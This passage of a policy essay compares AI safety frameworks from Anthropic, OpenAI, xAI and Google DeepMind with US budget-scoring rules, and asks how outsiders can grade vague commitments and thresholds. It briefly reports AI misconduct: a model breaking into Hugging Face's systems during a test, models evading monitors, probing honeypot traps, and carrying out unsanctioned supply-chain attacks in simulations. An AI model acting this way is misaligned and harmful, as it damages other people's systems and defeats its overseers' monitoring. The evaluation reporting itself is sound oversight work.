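The credit differs by less than a factor of two, but the chance of the dangerous outcome differs by a factor of five. These probabilities are invented, and a real grader would have little evidence for choosing real ones. CBO can look at decades of decisions by federal agencies, while the oldest safety framework dates from 2023.

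### Reading frameworks line by line

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use discretionary language even for actions as serious as pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final say. Some companies have also weakened their wording over time without a clear justification.

Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in its framework. As an invented example, suppose a company writes "If the system caused serious harm, we would shut it down", and the system then causes serious harm and keeps running. The company has failed to do what it said it would. If it had written "we may shut it down" instead, nothing it did could be inconsistent with that sentence.

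One of Google DeepMind's thresholds used to refer to AI progress at twice its 2020–2024 pace. The company replaced this with a reference to "historical rates", which removed both the multiple and the period. Suppose an index of AI progress rose by 4 points a year from 2010 to 2019, by 10 points a year from 2020 to 2024, and by 18 points in the year under review. Under the older wording, the threshold is 20 points, so the company has not crossed it. Under the newer wording, progress is three times as fast as the historical average if a reader counts from 2010, when the average is 6 points a year, but only 1.8 times as fast if they count from 2020. The change might have made the threshold stricter, but nobody outside the company can tell.

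Google DeepMind also replaced the names of its oversight bodies with the phrase "appropriate governance function". If a framework names a committee, employees know where to take a concern, and an auditor can ask for the minutes. If it doesn't, the company can decide afterwards that whoever looked at the problem was the appropriate function. A list of committees can go out of date when a company reorganises, but a framework could still specify that the reviewers must not report to the team launching the product and must be able to stop the launch.

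The most basic gap is in how companies define the risk they will tolerate. All twelve companies in SaferAI's study scored below 25% on this. Their thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition in numbers or words. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without an explicit tolerance still sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses. A company that promises only to keep risk "acceptable" can never break that promise, because whatever risk it accepts becomes the standard.

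A company can make a vague threshold clearer without giving a precise probability. Anthropic uses many adjectives in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, but explains several of them in footnotes. A "well-resourced team" might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The "small number" of specialists the team would otherwise need to recruit from means something like hundreds of people, and the harm must be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Readers could still argue about a borderline team, but they would agree that a student working alone is not a well-resourced team.

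Each of the vaguer phrases could be rewritten in a form that a reader could check.

| Wording | A version that readers could check |
|---|---|
| We "may" restrict the system | We will restrict it within 24 hours of confirming the harm |
| Faster than "historical rates" | At least twice the 2020–2024 average on a named index |
| An "appropriate governance function" will review it | A named committee outside the product team will review it and can stop the release |
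| Risk will remain "acceptable" | Risk will remain below a stated limit, and the company will publish its estimate |

### A threshold with worked arithmetic

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is an example of a more measurable definition. One way to cross it is for the pace of AI progress to double, for reasons that probably include automation. Anthropic counts the pace as doubled when developers make two normal years' progress in one year. It clarified the test in version 3.1 of its policy, in April 2026, and revised it again in July.

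In Anthropic's example of doubled progress, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. Two normal years would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so progress has doubled when a single year brings a gain of about 81-fold. Multiplying 9 by 2 would give 18, which is only about a third faster than normal. Anthropic also warns against confusing doubled progress with doubled researcher productivity, because doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double its results.

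An outsider can follow this arithmetic but can't supply the numbers. A company that achieves a 40-fold gain in one year may or may not have crossed the threshold, depending on how fast its algorithms were improving before.

| Normal yearly gain in computing power | Normal yearly gain in efficiency | Combined gain | Gain at double the pace | Does a 40-fold gain cross? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2× | 6× | 36× | Yes |
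| 3× | 2.5× | 7.5× | 56× | No |
| 3× | 3× | 9× | 81× | No |

A modest disagreement about the normal gain in efficiency changes the answer. Anthropic's figures of 3 and 3 are illustrative, and its policy doesn't state its actual rates. Even an outside reviewer who saw those rates might not be able to publish them, because reviewers must keep details such as a model's architecture, cost and size confidential.

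The arithmetic also covers only part of the test. Anthropic applies it to "AI aggregate capabilities" without naming an index. The company must also find it plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation rather than to more staff or computers. It can count a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed, and outsiders would then have no completed year of progress to check.

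Still, this definition is much better than "historical rates". Two auditors with access to the company's records would know what to calculate, and if they disagreed, they could find out which input was responsible. With "historical rates", they would first have to agree on what the term meant.

### Do fines reward vague drafting?

Under SB 53, California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so a company can reduce its risk by promising less. A company that misses its own 30-day deadline for a test risks a fine that it could have mostly avoided by promising to test "as appropriate."

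The fine does give developers an incentive to word their promises vaguely, but on its own it seems to be a weak one. Even the smallest developer covered, with annual revenue just above $500 million, takes in about $1.4 million a day, more than the $1 million maximum fine for one violation. If a precise promise carried a 10% chance of a violation and the state always collected the full fine, the expected cost would be $100,000. Uncertainty about what counts as a violation could matter more. If a court treated each day of a breach as a separate violation, the total could grow quickly, and a cautious lawyer might advise vague wording to avoid that risk.

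The timing also shows that fines can't be the main cause of vague wording. xAI switched from "would" to "may" before California's governor signed SB 53, and SaferAI's researchers found discretionary language throughout the industry before the law took effect in January 2026. Companies may have seen regulation coming. But the risk of embarrassing headlines about broken promises also gives them a reason to be vague, even without a law.

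Anthropic's documents are consistent with the worry about fines but don't prove it. Anthropic defines "catastrophic risk" by its plain meaning in its voluntary policy and leaves the SB 53 definition to its separate compliance documents. A company afraid of fines would have a motive to move its more ambitious promises out of the document the state can enforce. Anthropic's more ordinary explanation is that it wants the policy to stay focused on its most important measures. A grader could test the two explanations by comparing how often each document contains firm deadlines and phrases such as "as appropriate". If the documents covered the same subjects and the legally required one was consistently vaguer, the worry about fines would look stronger.

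Having someone other than the company set a minimum level of detail would be a better remedy than removing the fines, because without fines a company could break a precise promise with no legal penalty. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to supply frameworks that meet specified criteria for risk management, so they have less room to protect themselves by saying little. Graders can add some pressure by giving vague promises no credit, but a company that fears lawsuits more than bad grades will still make them.

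### The case for leaving room

A precise rule can still be wrong. Anthropic's first policy contained specific numbers for testing, including a sixfold safety buffer and a requirement to use 1% of computing power to draw out a model's full abilities. The company replaced them with more general requirements in October 2024. It explained that specific methods could become outdated and that the science of testing was not mature enough to say with confidence how large the buffer should be. Tests chosen in advance could also miss new dangers or raise alarms too early.

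This is a serious objection to any grader who rewards precision. Two readers could agree that a company had spent 1% of its computing power on a test and still not know whether the model was dangerous. Anthropic's difficulties with its research threshold also support the objection. It revised the definition twice in a little over three months and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A less candid company could have avoided the embarrassment by leaving the definition vague from the start.

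Stelling and colleagues suggest that current frameworks may be more useful for helping companies develop their own risk management than for helping outsiders hold those companies to account. A framework can be valuable to the people who use it even if it contains nothing a grader can check.

A company that doesn't yet know the right test can still commit to who will choose it, when they will publish it and what happens in the meantime. For example, it could promise to treat any model more capable than its current one as above the threshold until an outside reviewer accepts the test. That default would put the burden of the uncertainty on the company and give it a reason to develop the test quickly. But the default could also hold back a harmless model for months, so a company might reasonably reserve it for the most severe risks.

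Anthropic prefers safety arguments to fixed lists of controls, which gives developers a different kind of flexibility. It concedes that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and thinks third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate. Their decisions could make a loosely worded standard gradable, because readers who disagreed about an argument could still agree on whether the third party had accepted it. Under Anthropic's current procedures, though, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision.

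### The test of two readers

A grader should credit a commitment only if two independent readers, given the same evidence, would agree on whether the company had met or broken it. To test this, the grader could write several short cases for each clause, including clear successes, clear failures and borderline ones. The readers would judge them separately, without knowing which company wrote the clause.

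The test cases need to include failures, because readers can often agree by chance. If each reader marked 80% of cases as "met" out of habit, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A clause passes only if both readers can also recognise a breach. The grader should ask the company to judge the same cases before any dispute arises. In the detention-centre bill, CBO and the Indian Health Service would have discovered their disagreement this way, and Congress could have fixed the clause.

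Four passages from Anthropic's current policy show how the rule would work.

| Commitment | Would two readers agree? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Yes, from the public record | Credit it if Anthropic keeps to the schedule |
| Share unredacted reports with at least 200 employees | Yes, if they could see company records | Credit it once an outsider has confirmed it |
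| "Aim to minimize redactions" | No | List it without credit |
| "Strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances | No | List it without credit |

This is stricter than SaferAI's method, which gives partial marks for a partial description. It will sometimes be unfair to a company that is honestly unsure what to promise, because "we don't know yet" gets the same score as deliberate evasion. The grader can reduce the unfairness by publishing the company's explanation beside the clause, much as CBO can describe effects in words when it can't estimate them.

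A promise that passes the test is clear, but it may still be weak. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, and the rest of those staff receive minimally redacted versions. Anthropic explained that some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. Two readers could check either version, and the new one contains a number, but it guarantees fewer people access to the unredacted reports. A grader who rewarded precision alone would miss this change, so graders should give credit only to clear promises and base the amount on what is promised.

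## What happens when a threshold is reached?

A company can set a clear threshold, promise a clear response, and then do something else when a model reaches the threshold. Over the past four decades, Congress has passed several laws that were supposed to cut spending automatically in stated circumstances. When those circumstances arose, it usually changed the law or cancelled the cuts. Two AI developers faced a similar test in 2026. Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that a model had reached one of its thresholds, and it replaced that threshold. OpenAI reached a threshold, slowed its work, and released the model less than four weeks after its first warning.

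### The automatic cuts of 1985

By 1985 the federal deficit had passed $200 billion, and Congress had to raise the limit on government borrowing above $2 trillion. Senators Phil Gramm, Warren Rudman and Ernest Hollings attached a plan to the borrowing bill. Their law, known as Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, set a maximum deficit for each year, falling to zero in fiscal 1991. If the forecast deficit for the coming year exceeded the target by more than $10 billion, the president had to cancel enough spending to meet the target. Half of this automatic cut, called a *sequester*, came from defence and half from other programmes. Social Security, interest on the debt and many programmes for poor people were exempt.

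Few supporters wanted the cuts to happen, and Rudman himself called the law "a bad idea whose time has come". Supporters hoped the threat would be unpleasant enough to make both parties negotiate.

| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985, $ billion | Target set in 1987, $ billion | Actual deficit, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | – | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
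| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

The government missed every target in the table, including the easier ones that Congress adopted in 1987. The new schedule moved the deadline for a balanced budget to 1993, but the deficit that year was $255 billion.

The law's main weakness was that cuts depended only on a deficit forecast made around the start of the year. If the deficit turned out larger than forecast, no further cuts followed, and the excess didn't count against the next year. Everyone who disliked the cuts therefore had a reason to prefer an optimistic forecast. For fiscal 1989, the official forecast was just under the $146 billion that would have triggered cuts, but the actual deficit was about $7 billion above that level.

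The $10 billion allowance made small changes in the deficit forecast more valuable. For fiscal 1990 the target was $100 billion and the forecast was about $116 billion, so the law required $16 billion of cuts. A forecast of $109 billion would have required none, so making the forecast $7 billion more optimistic could have spared Congress all of those cuts.

The 1990 deficit was nearly double the forecast, only partly because the forecast was optimistic. The government also spent almost $60 billion that year dealing with failed banks and savings institutions, and a recession began in the summer.

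Sequesters did sometimes take effect. The first, of $11.7 billion, began in March 1986. President Reagan ordered another of about $23 billion in the autumn of 1987, but after that October's stock market crash he and Congress replaced it with a negotiated package. The $16 billion sequester for fiscal 1990 ran for several months before Congress substituted a smaller one. A year later the law required more than $80 billion of cuts just as the economy was weakening. President George H. W. Bush and Congress instead agreed on a plan to reduce deficits by nearly $500 billion over five years, and replaced the deficit targets with different rules.

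The law had some effect. The deficit fell from about 5% of the economy in 1986 to under 3% in 1989, helped by growth and perhaps by pressure from the targets. The threatened cuts also helped force the 1990 agreement. But the budget was not balanced on schedule, so anyone who had counted a balanced budget as an achievement in 1985 would have been badly wrong.

The 1990 rules limited annual appropriations and required Congress to pay for new tax cuts and benefits. Congress controls those decisions, whereas the deficit also depends on the economy. People grading AI safety commitments can use the same distinction. A company can't always predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, but it controls how it responds, so the grade should depend mainly on the response.

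### Who may order the cuts?

Under the 1985 law, CBO and the White House budget office each estimated the deficit. Charles Bowsher, the comptroller general, then reviewed their figures and told the president what to cut, and the president had to order exactly those cuts. Bowsher ran the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress.

Representative Mike Synar of Oklahoma challenged the arrangement in court. In July 1986, the Supreme Court struck it down by seven votes to two in *Bowsher v. Synar*. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that deciding what the law required and which cuts would satisfy it was executive work. Congress could remove the comptroller general for reasons such as inefficiency or neglect of duty, so letting him order cuts would give Congress control over how the government carried out the law, which the Constitution leaves to the executive.

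Justice Byron White thought this danger was largely imaginary, because Congress had never removed a comptroller general and could do so only through a joint resolution, which the president could veto. Justice Harry Blackmun would have struck down the old removal power and kept the new trigger.

The law provided that if the courts rejected its main procedure, a joint committee would put the same cuts to a vote. Congress used this fallback to reaffirm the 1986 sequester. Because cuts that need a vote aren't automatic, Congress in 1987 gave the decisive estimate to the White House budget office, whose director the president can fire at will. This solved the constitutional problem, but an office with a political interest in the forecast now determined whether the cuts would happen.

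The ruling concerns the separation of powers in the US government and has no legal bearing on a company's safety policy, but a company faces the same practical question of who decides whether a threshold has been crossed. The decision is less trustworthy if the people it would burden can make it themselves or replace whoever does.

### Triggers that Congress cancelled

The pay-as-you-go law of 2010 also has a trigger. The White House budget office records the cost of each new tax or benefit law, averaged over five years on one tally and ten years on another. At the end of Congress's annual session, if either tally shows a net cost for the coming year, the president must order spending cuts to cover it. The cut to Medicare can't exceed 4%, and Social Security and many other programmes are exempt.

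The 2017 tax act shows why the law led to no cuts from 2010 to 2025. CBO estimated that the act would require $136 billion of cuts in 2018. Medicare could supply about $25 billion, and eliminating every other eligible programme would have supplied at most $90 billion, leaving the government $21 billion short. Congress cancelled the cuts in a stopgap spending law that President Trump signed on the same day as the tax act.

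After the pandemic relief act of 2021, Congress instead moved the debt on the tally to a later year, and then moved it again. In November 2025, the law that ended a long government shutdown cleared the tally, including the cost of that year's tax act. Cancelling the cuts usually takes 60 votes in the Senate, so some opponents of the original law have to vote to cancel them. They have generally been willing, because otherwise they would share the blame for cutting Medicare to pay for a bill they had voted against.

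The 2010 health reform created a trigger that never went off. It provided for a 15-member Independent Payment Advisory Board, which had to propose savings if Medicare's chief actuary projected that spending per person would grow faster than a target. The proposals would take effect unless Congress passed an alternative that saved as much. If the board did not act, the health secretary would. Opponents said unelected officials would end up rationing care, although the law forbade the board to do so.

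Medicare spending grew slowly, so the actuary never made the finding that would have started the process. No president nominated anyone to the board, and Congress repealed it in February 2018. CBO estimated that the repeal would cost $17.5 billion over ten years, because there had been some chance that the board's powers would be needed. The case shows that a trigger can lose its support before anyone has tested it, but not whether Congress would have allowed the savings.

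Another trigger did lead to cuts. In 2011 Congress told a special committee to find at least $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years, with automatic cuts to follow if it failed. The committee failed, and on 1 March 2013 President Obama ordered the first cuts, of about $85 billion. Congress later relaxed the limits on annual appropriations several times. But a 2% cut in Medicare payments has continued, apart from a suspension during the pandemic, and Congress has repeatedly extended it to help pay for other laws.

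The 2011 cuts probably worked better because they were small enough for the government to carry out, and because cancelling them required agreement between a Republican House and a Democratic Senate and president, who wanted different replacements. If so, the clarity of a trigger matters less than the size of the response and the number of people who must agree to cancel it, which is small in most AI companies.

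### Anthropic's research threshold

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy contained a threshold called AI R&D-4. A model would cross it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

On 10 February Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on judgements more subjective than it would like. It had given a similar warning in November 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.5 and promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 with the February announcement.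 Anthropic thus did some of the work that reaching the threshold would have required, without finding that a model had reached it.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced AI R&D-4 and the threshold above it with a single threshold based on a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic no longer commits to making an affirmative case. It recommends that all developers provide a "strong argument" about safety at that threshold, and its own regular Risk Reports may include some of the same material.

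Version 3.0 also removed the language behind Anthropic's implied promise to pause. Earlier versions described the policy as a public promise that Anthropic would not train or release models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged that moving away from this promise was the biggest change in the new version.

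The dates don't show why Anthropic made these changes. The rewrite covered the whole policy, and the company's difficulty with AI R&D-4 went back at least to November. A grader should record the sequence and the stated reasons, and leave motive out of the score.

One of those reasons was competition. Another was that if crossing a threshold would oblige Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work, the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed, which could mislead the public about the risk. Gramm-Rudman-Hollings lends this argument some support, since officials facing unwelcome cuts produced a forecast just below the threshold that would trigger them.

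A hypothetical example shows how strong the incentive to hide a crossing could be. Suppose declaring a threshold would delay a model by three months and cost the company $500 million, while hiding the crossing would risk California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation. Even if the company were certain to be caught, the fine alone would not make declaring the cheaper choice. If declaring instead required only a report that cost $200,000 to write, a more than one-in-five chance of paying the fine would make declaring cheaper. But the report would protect people much less than the delay would.

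The argument therefore supports separating the finding that a model has crossed a threshold from the burden that follows, which can be done in more than one way. Anthropic reduced the response that a finding automatically triggers. It could instead have kept the response and let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic says that no well-established organisations exist to review its risk reports more broadly. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create them, for example by committing to work with them.

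Critics complain that Anthropic let people believe the promise to pause was firmer than it was. The policy always had an exception, and Williams and Freund trace how it widened. At first it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it applied if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, in which case Anthropic would also have pressed the US government to regulate. That change made the promise considerably easier to escape, more than a year before the company withdrew it.

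Williams and Freund at first viewed version 3.0 rather negatively but came to view it more positively. They consider two ways Anthropic could have kept its promise. It could have paused and fallen behind, or it could have used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't. They think it was better to drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks.

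They also see a loss. Releasing a model without adequate safeguards would once have broken a well-known promise and drawn heavy scrutiny, possibly from regulators. If Anthropic now reports that the risk is unacceptable but defends the release anyway, it is unlikely to face the same scrutiny. A pause would also have credibly signaled danger to other companies and governments. They worry less about this loss than some critics do, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. Their view of what Anthropic would probably do is reasonable, but it also suggests that graders had been giving the promise too much credit.

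Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. That sentence deserves no credit because every company has that freedom.

Zinner reported that Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the new threshold, based on what it expected from future models. This fits Anthropic's argument about incentives, because the response attached to this threshold is to pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap, which is much less demanding than a pause. One case can't prove that the less demanding response led to the disclosure, especially since a company that misleads investors in a securities filing faces separate penalties. The public learned that Anthropic considered an important threshold met, but the drawback of the change is that the policy did not require the company to stop anything.

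### OpenAI reaches "Critical"

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards good enough for a Critical model.

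AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the rewritten framework clearly better than the first version but too vague to be much of a commitment, because it didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Soon afterwards OpenAI tested a different model, Astra, and on 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capabilities. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI set out stricter requirements for isolation, encryption and monitoring, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet them. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that development would slow until the right safeguards were in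 place, "as required by the company's preparedness framework".

The framework's word was "halt", however. The table compares its main provisions with what OpenAI did.

| Provision in version 2 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Announced a rewrite on 18 August, after it could no longer rule out Critical for Astra |
| Halt development until Critical standards are specified | Paused work that missed its new security requirements and let other work continue |
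| Sufficient safeguards during development | Added isolation, encryption, monitoring and alignment tests before internal use |
| Sufficient safeguards before release | Judged them sufficient and released Astra on 3 September |

Whether OpenAI kept the second provision depends on what "specified" means. If the requirements it announced in August were the Critical standards, OpenAI met the condition for resuming work almost at once, at least for work that complied with them. If the standards had to appear in the framework, or be detailed enough for an outsider to check, OpenAI should have stopped all further development of Astra. The framework lists security controls for High models but none for Critical ones. It also doesn't state whether the halt begins when the company can't rule out that a model is Critical or only when it confirms that it is. Careful readers could disagree on both points,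 so a grader should record the halt as disputed.

The pause that attracted the most attention was a two-week stop in reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the stop and cited both the Hugging Face breach and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two weeks later, ties the stop to the breach. A grader who counted the stop as a response to the Critical threshold would be crediting the framework with a pause that the breach probably caused.

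Other work stopped for longer. OpenAI held back its largest training run until 28 August, and in mid-August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for better security. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI accepted these delays and the added expense after announcing that it might have reached a threshold whose written penalty was a halt. This is some evidence against the view that a company will always stay quiet about reaching a threshold if the penalty is heavy, although OpenAI was already under scrutiny over the breach and applied the penalty flexibly.

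On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, its first model at that level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, made a recommendation and that the company's leadership then judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers. It has since rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical as well.

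Outside tests support the ratings. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the firm's hard challenges, compared with 17% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the highest category. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

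The institute's test had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The institute considers the result to support the Critical rating of both models, and it is good evidence that OpenAI was right to declare the threshold crossed. But the test ran with the models' safeguards switched off, so a grader can't use it to judge whether those safeguards are good enough.

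The evidence on that question is mixed. OpenAI set traps in a simulated test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the traps in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempted cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. But OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when instructed to try. Six days after the release, OpenAI added that seeing no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that Astra was reliable in other settings.

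The UK institute (AISI) then found such a setting. A September post listed by AISI reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. Both results can be right, because the tests differ. Still, a grader should not treat "sufficient" as settled when the company that wanted to release the model made the judgement.

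### Who makes the final decision

Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses makes the final decision. Leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board may reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide together. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report in some cases where the company relies on comparisons with competitors. In April 2026, the Trust gained the power to ask for an outside review of these reports.

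| Trigger | Who finds that it applies | Who decides on the response | Who can change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 pay-as-you-go law | White House budget office | Nobody: the president must order the cuts | Congress and the president, by passing a law |
| OpenAI's framework | Safety Advisory Group, subject to leadership | Chief executive or a chosen deputy | The board |
| Anthropic's policy | Chief executive and responsible officer | The same two people | Board and Trust, in some cases |

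Congress removed the president's discretion over the cuts, then prevented them all by passing new laws. The two companies leave their decision-makers more discretion, and changing a company's policy is easier than passing a law. At OpenAI, amendments go through the same process as other safety decisions, so the chief executive can approve a change to the rule that binds their own decisions.

Executives may not always choose speed. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described OpenAI's slowdown as a role reversal, since Anthropic has traditionally been more cautious in public. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if developers followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. But at both companies the outcome depended on what a few people thought at the time, and a grader can't give credit in advance for how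 they will judge later cases.

A grader also has to establish which text applies. In December 2026, Anthropic's policy is at version 3.4, from July. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, still appears to be in force, and OpenAI applies it in its posts about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a replacement was on the way. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for the company's new training practices as work in progress, but the posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* page include no new version of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties, but it calls the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach.

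### Keeping the old rule on the record

A grader should log every threshold, every change to it and the action the company took. When a model approaches a threshold, the grader should keep scoring the company against the version in force at that time, even if the company later adopts another. Scoring only against the later version can make a miss look smaller. In the budget table, the government missed the 1987 target for fiscal 1988 by $11 billion, but it missed the target it had originally set for that year by $47 billion.

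The approach begins when the company first announces that it can't confidently rule out having reached the threshold, or when a credible outside test suggests the same, whichever comes first. Without the second condition, the rule could discourage candour, because only companies that voiced their doubts would lose the freedom to rewrite the threshold. For the same reason, admitting uncertainty should never lower a grade by itself.

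The two cases from 2026 would produce these entries.

| | Anthropic, AI R&D-4 | OpenAI, Critical cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Approach begins | November 2025 | 7 August 2026 |
| Version that applies | 2.2 | 2 |
| Response required | An affirmative case once a model crosses | A halt until standards exist, then sufficient safeguards |
| Action taken | Found no crossing, published a sabotage report, replaced the threshold | Paused some work, added safeguards, released the model |
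| Status | Unresolved | Halt disputed; safeguards in place, but sufficiency judged by OpenAI |

Anthropic could close its entry by stating whether its current models would cross AI R&D-4 as version 2.2 defined it, and by publishing the affirmative case if they would. OpenAI could close part of its entry by publishing its Critical standards and the dates it adopted them. If the standards existed before the remaining work on Astra continued, OpenAI would look much closer to having kept the halt provision.

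Companies will object that this ties them to rules they have good reason to abandon. Anthropic's old threshold did depend on subjective judgements, and OpenAI wrote most of its framework before it had a model like Astra. The log should record those explanations, and the new version should apply to any threshold that no model is yet approaching. The old version needs to apply only until the company has either done what it promised or explained publicly, case by case, why it did not. If the new version is stricter, the grader can report both results, since the old version allows a company to do more.

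A company's own records make grading easier. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and extended the interval to six months. A grader would record a three-day miss under the old rule and apply the six-month interval to the next round. The miss was trivial, but outsiders could identify it only because the original deadline was still on record.

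## How should forecasts and claimed benefits be counted when they cannot yet be checked?

AI developers make predictions as well as promises. A company may predict that its models will do little harm, or that the world will be safer if a careful company stays among the leaders, and nobody can check either prediction when the company makes it. Budget scorekeepers face a similar problem when politicians predict that a tax cut will make the economy grow. They have some practice in deciding which effects to count, and they can compare old estimates with what happened later. People who grade AI safety commitments can borrow part of that practice, but they have much less evidence to compare with predictions about catastrophic risk.

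### A tax cut that pays for part of itself

Suppose an economy produces $30 trillion a year and the government plans to cut income tax. If nobody changed their behaviour, the cut would cost $1,000 billion over ten years. But lower rates lead some people to take more of their pay as taxable wages instead of untaxed benefits, which recovers $50 billion of the lost revenue. A conventional estimate, which holds total output fixed, therefore puts the cost at $950 billion.

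For a dynamic estimate, suppose people also work and invest more, raising output by an average of 0.3% over the decade. That adds $900 billion to incomes. If the government collects 20 cents of each extra dollar, it recovers $180 billion.

| Average rise in output | Revenue recovered, $ billion | Cost of the tax cut, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| None (conventional estimate) | 0 | 950 |
| 0.1% | 60 | 890 |
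| 0.3% | 180 | 770 |
| 0.6% | 360 | 590 |
| 1.6% | 960 | About zero |

An economist who expects 0.1% and one who expects 0.6% are $300 billion apart. Later statistics couldn't easily show who was right, because ordinary booms and recessions change output by much more than that difference.

### When growth belongs in the score

Douglas Elmendorf, the CBO director who declined to score a speech, has argued since leaving the agency that official estimates should more often include a policy's effects on economic growth. Elmendorf (2015), in *Dynamic Scoring*, favoured including them for major spending and tax proposals but not for minor ones. Elmendorf, Hubbard and Williams (2025), in another paper called *Dynamic Scoring*, found that better models had made this more feasible. They also warned that dynamic estimates take much longer to produce, and that some areas have too little research to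 support a credible figure.

They think the research on immigration is good enough. In 2006 Congress considered a bill whose purpose was to change how many people came to the country. A conventional estimate would have held the population fixed, but CBO and the Joint Committee's staff counted the new residents, and they did the same for another bill in 2013. That year CBO put further effects, such as productivity gains from skilled immigrants, in a separate analysis. Elmendorf describes this in a podcast, Eberly, Edelberg and colleagues' *What is the value of dynamic scoring for legislators?* (2024). His co-author Glenn Hubbard adds that counting immigrants can turn a cost into a saving, depending on what they earn. Hubbard is less confident about faster permits for infrastructure, where "we may not know enough".

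Hubbard answers the objection that growth effects are too uncertain to count by pointing out that conventional estimates also contain guesses about how people will respond, and nobody proposes leaving those out. That is a fair answer about uncertainty, but it doesn't deal with bias. Shaviro (2018) describes an argument by the economist Greg Leiserson that dynamic scoring, as practised, leans towards tax cuts because it counts the growth they produce but neglects the people who will lose out later when the government has less revenue.

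Either political side can press for biased scores. Equitable Growth's *Fall 2015 Brookings Panel on Economic Activity Weblogging* (2015) describes a lecture that a career Treasury economist gave Brad DeLong, then working in the Clinton administration. The economist complained that DeLong's side had an "exaggerated belief" in public investment and ordered favourable scores to match, and that the other side did the same for its own policies.

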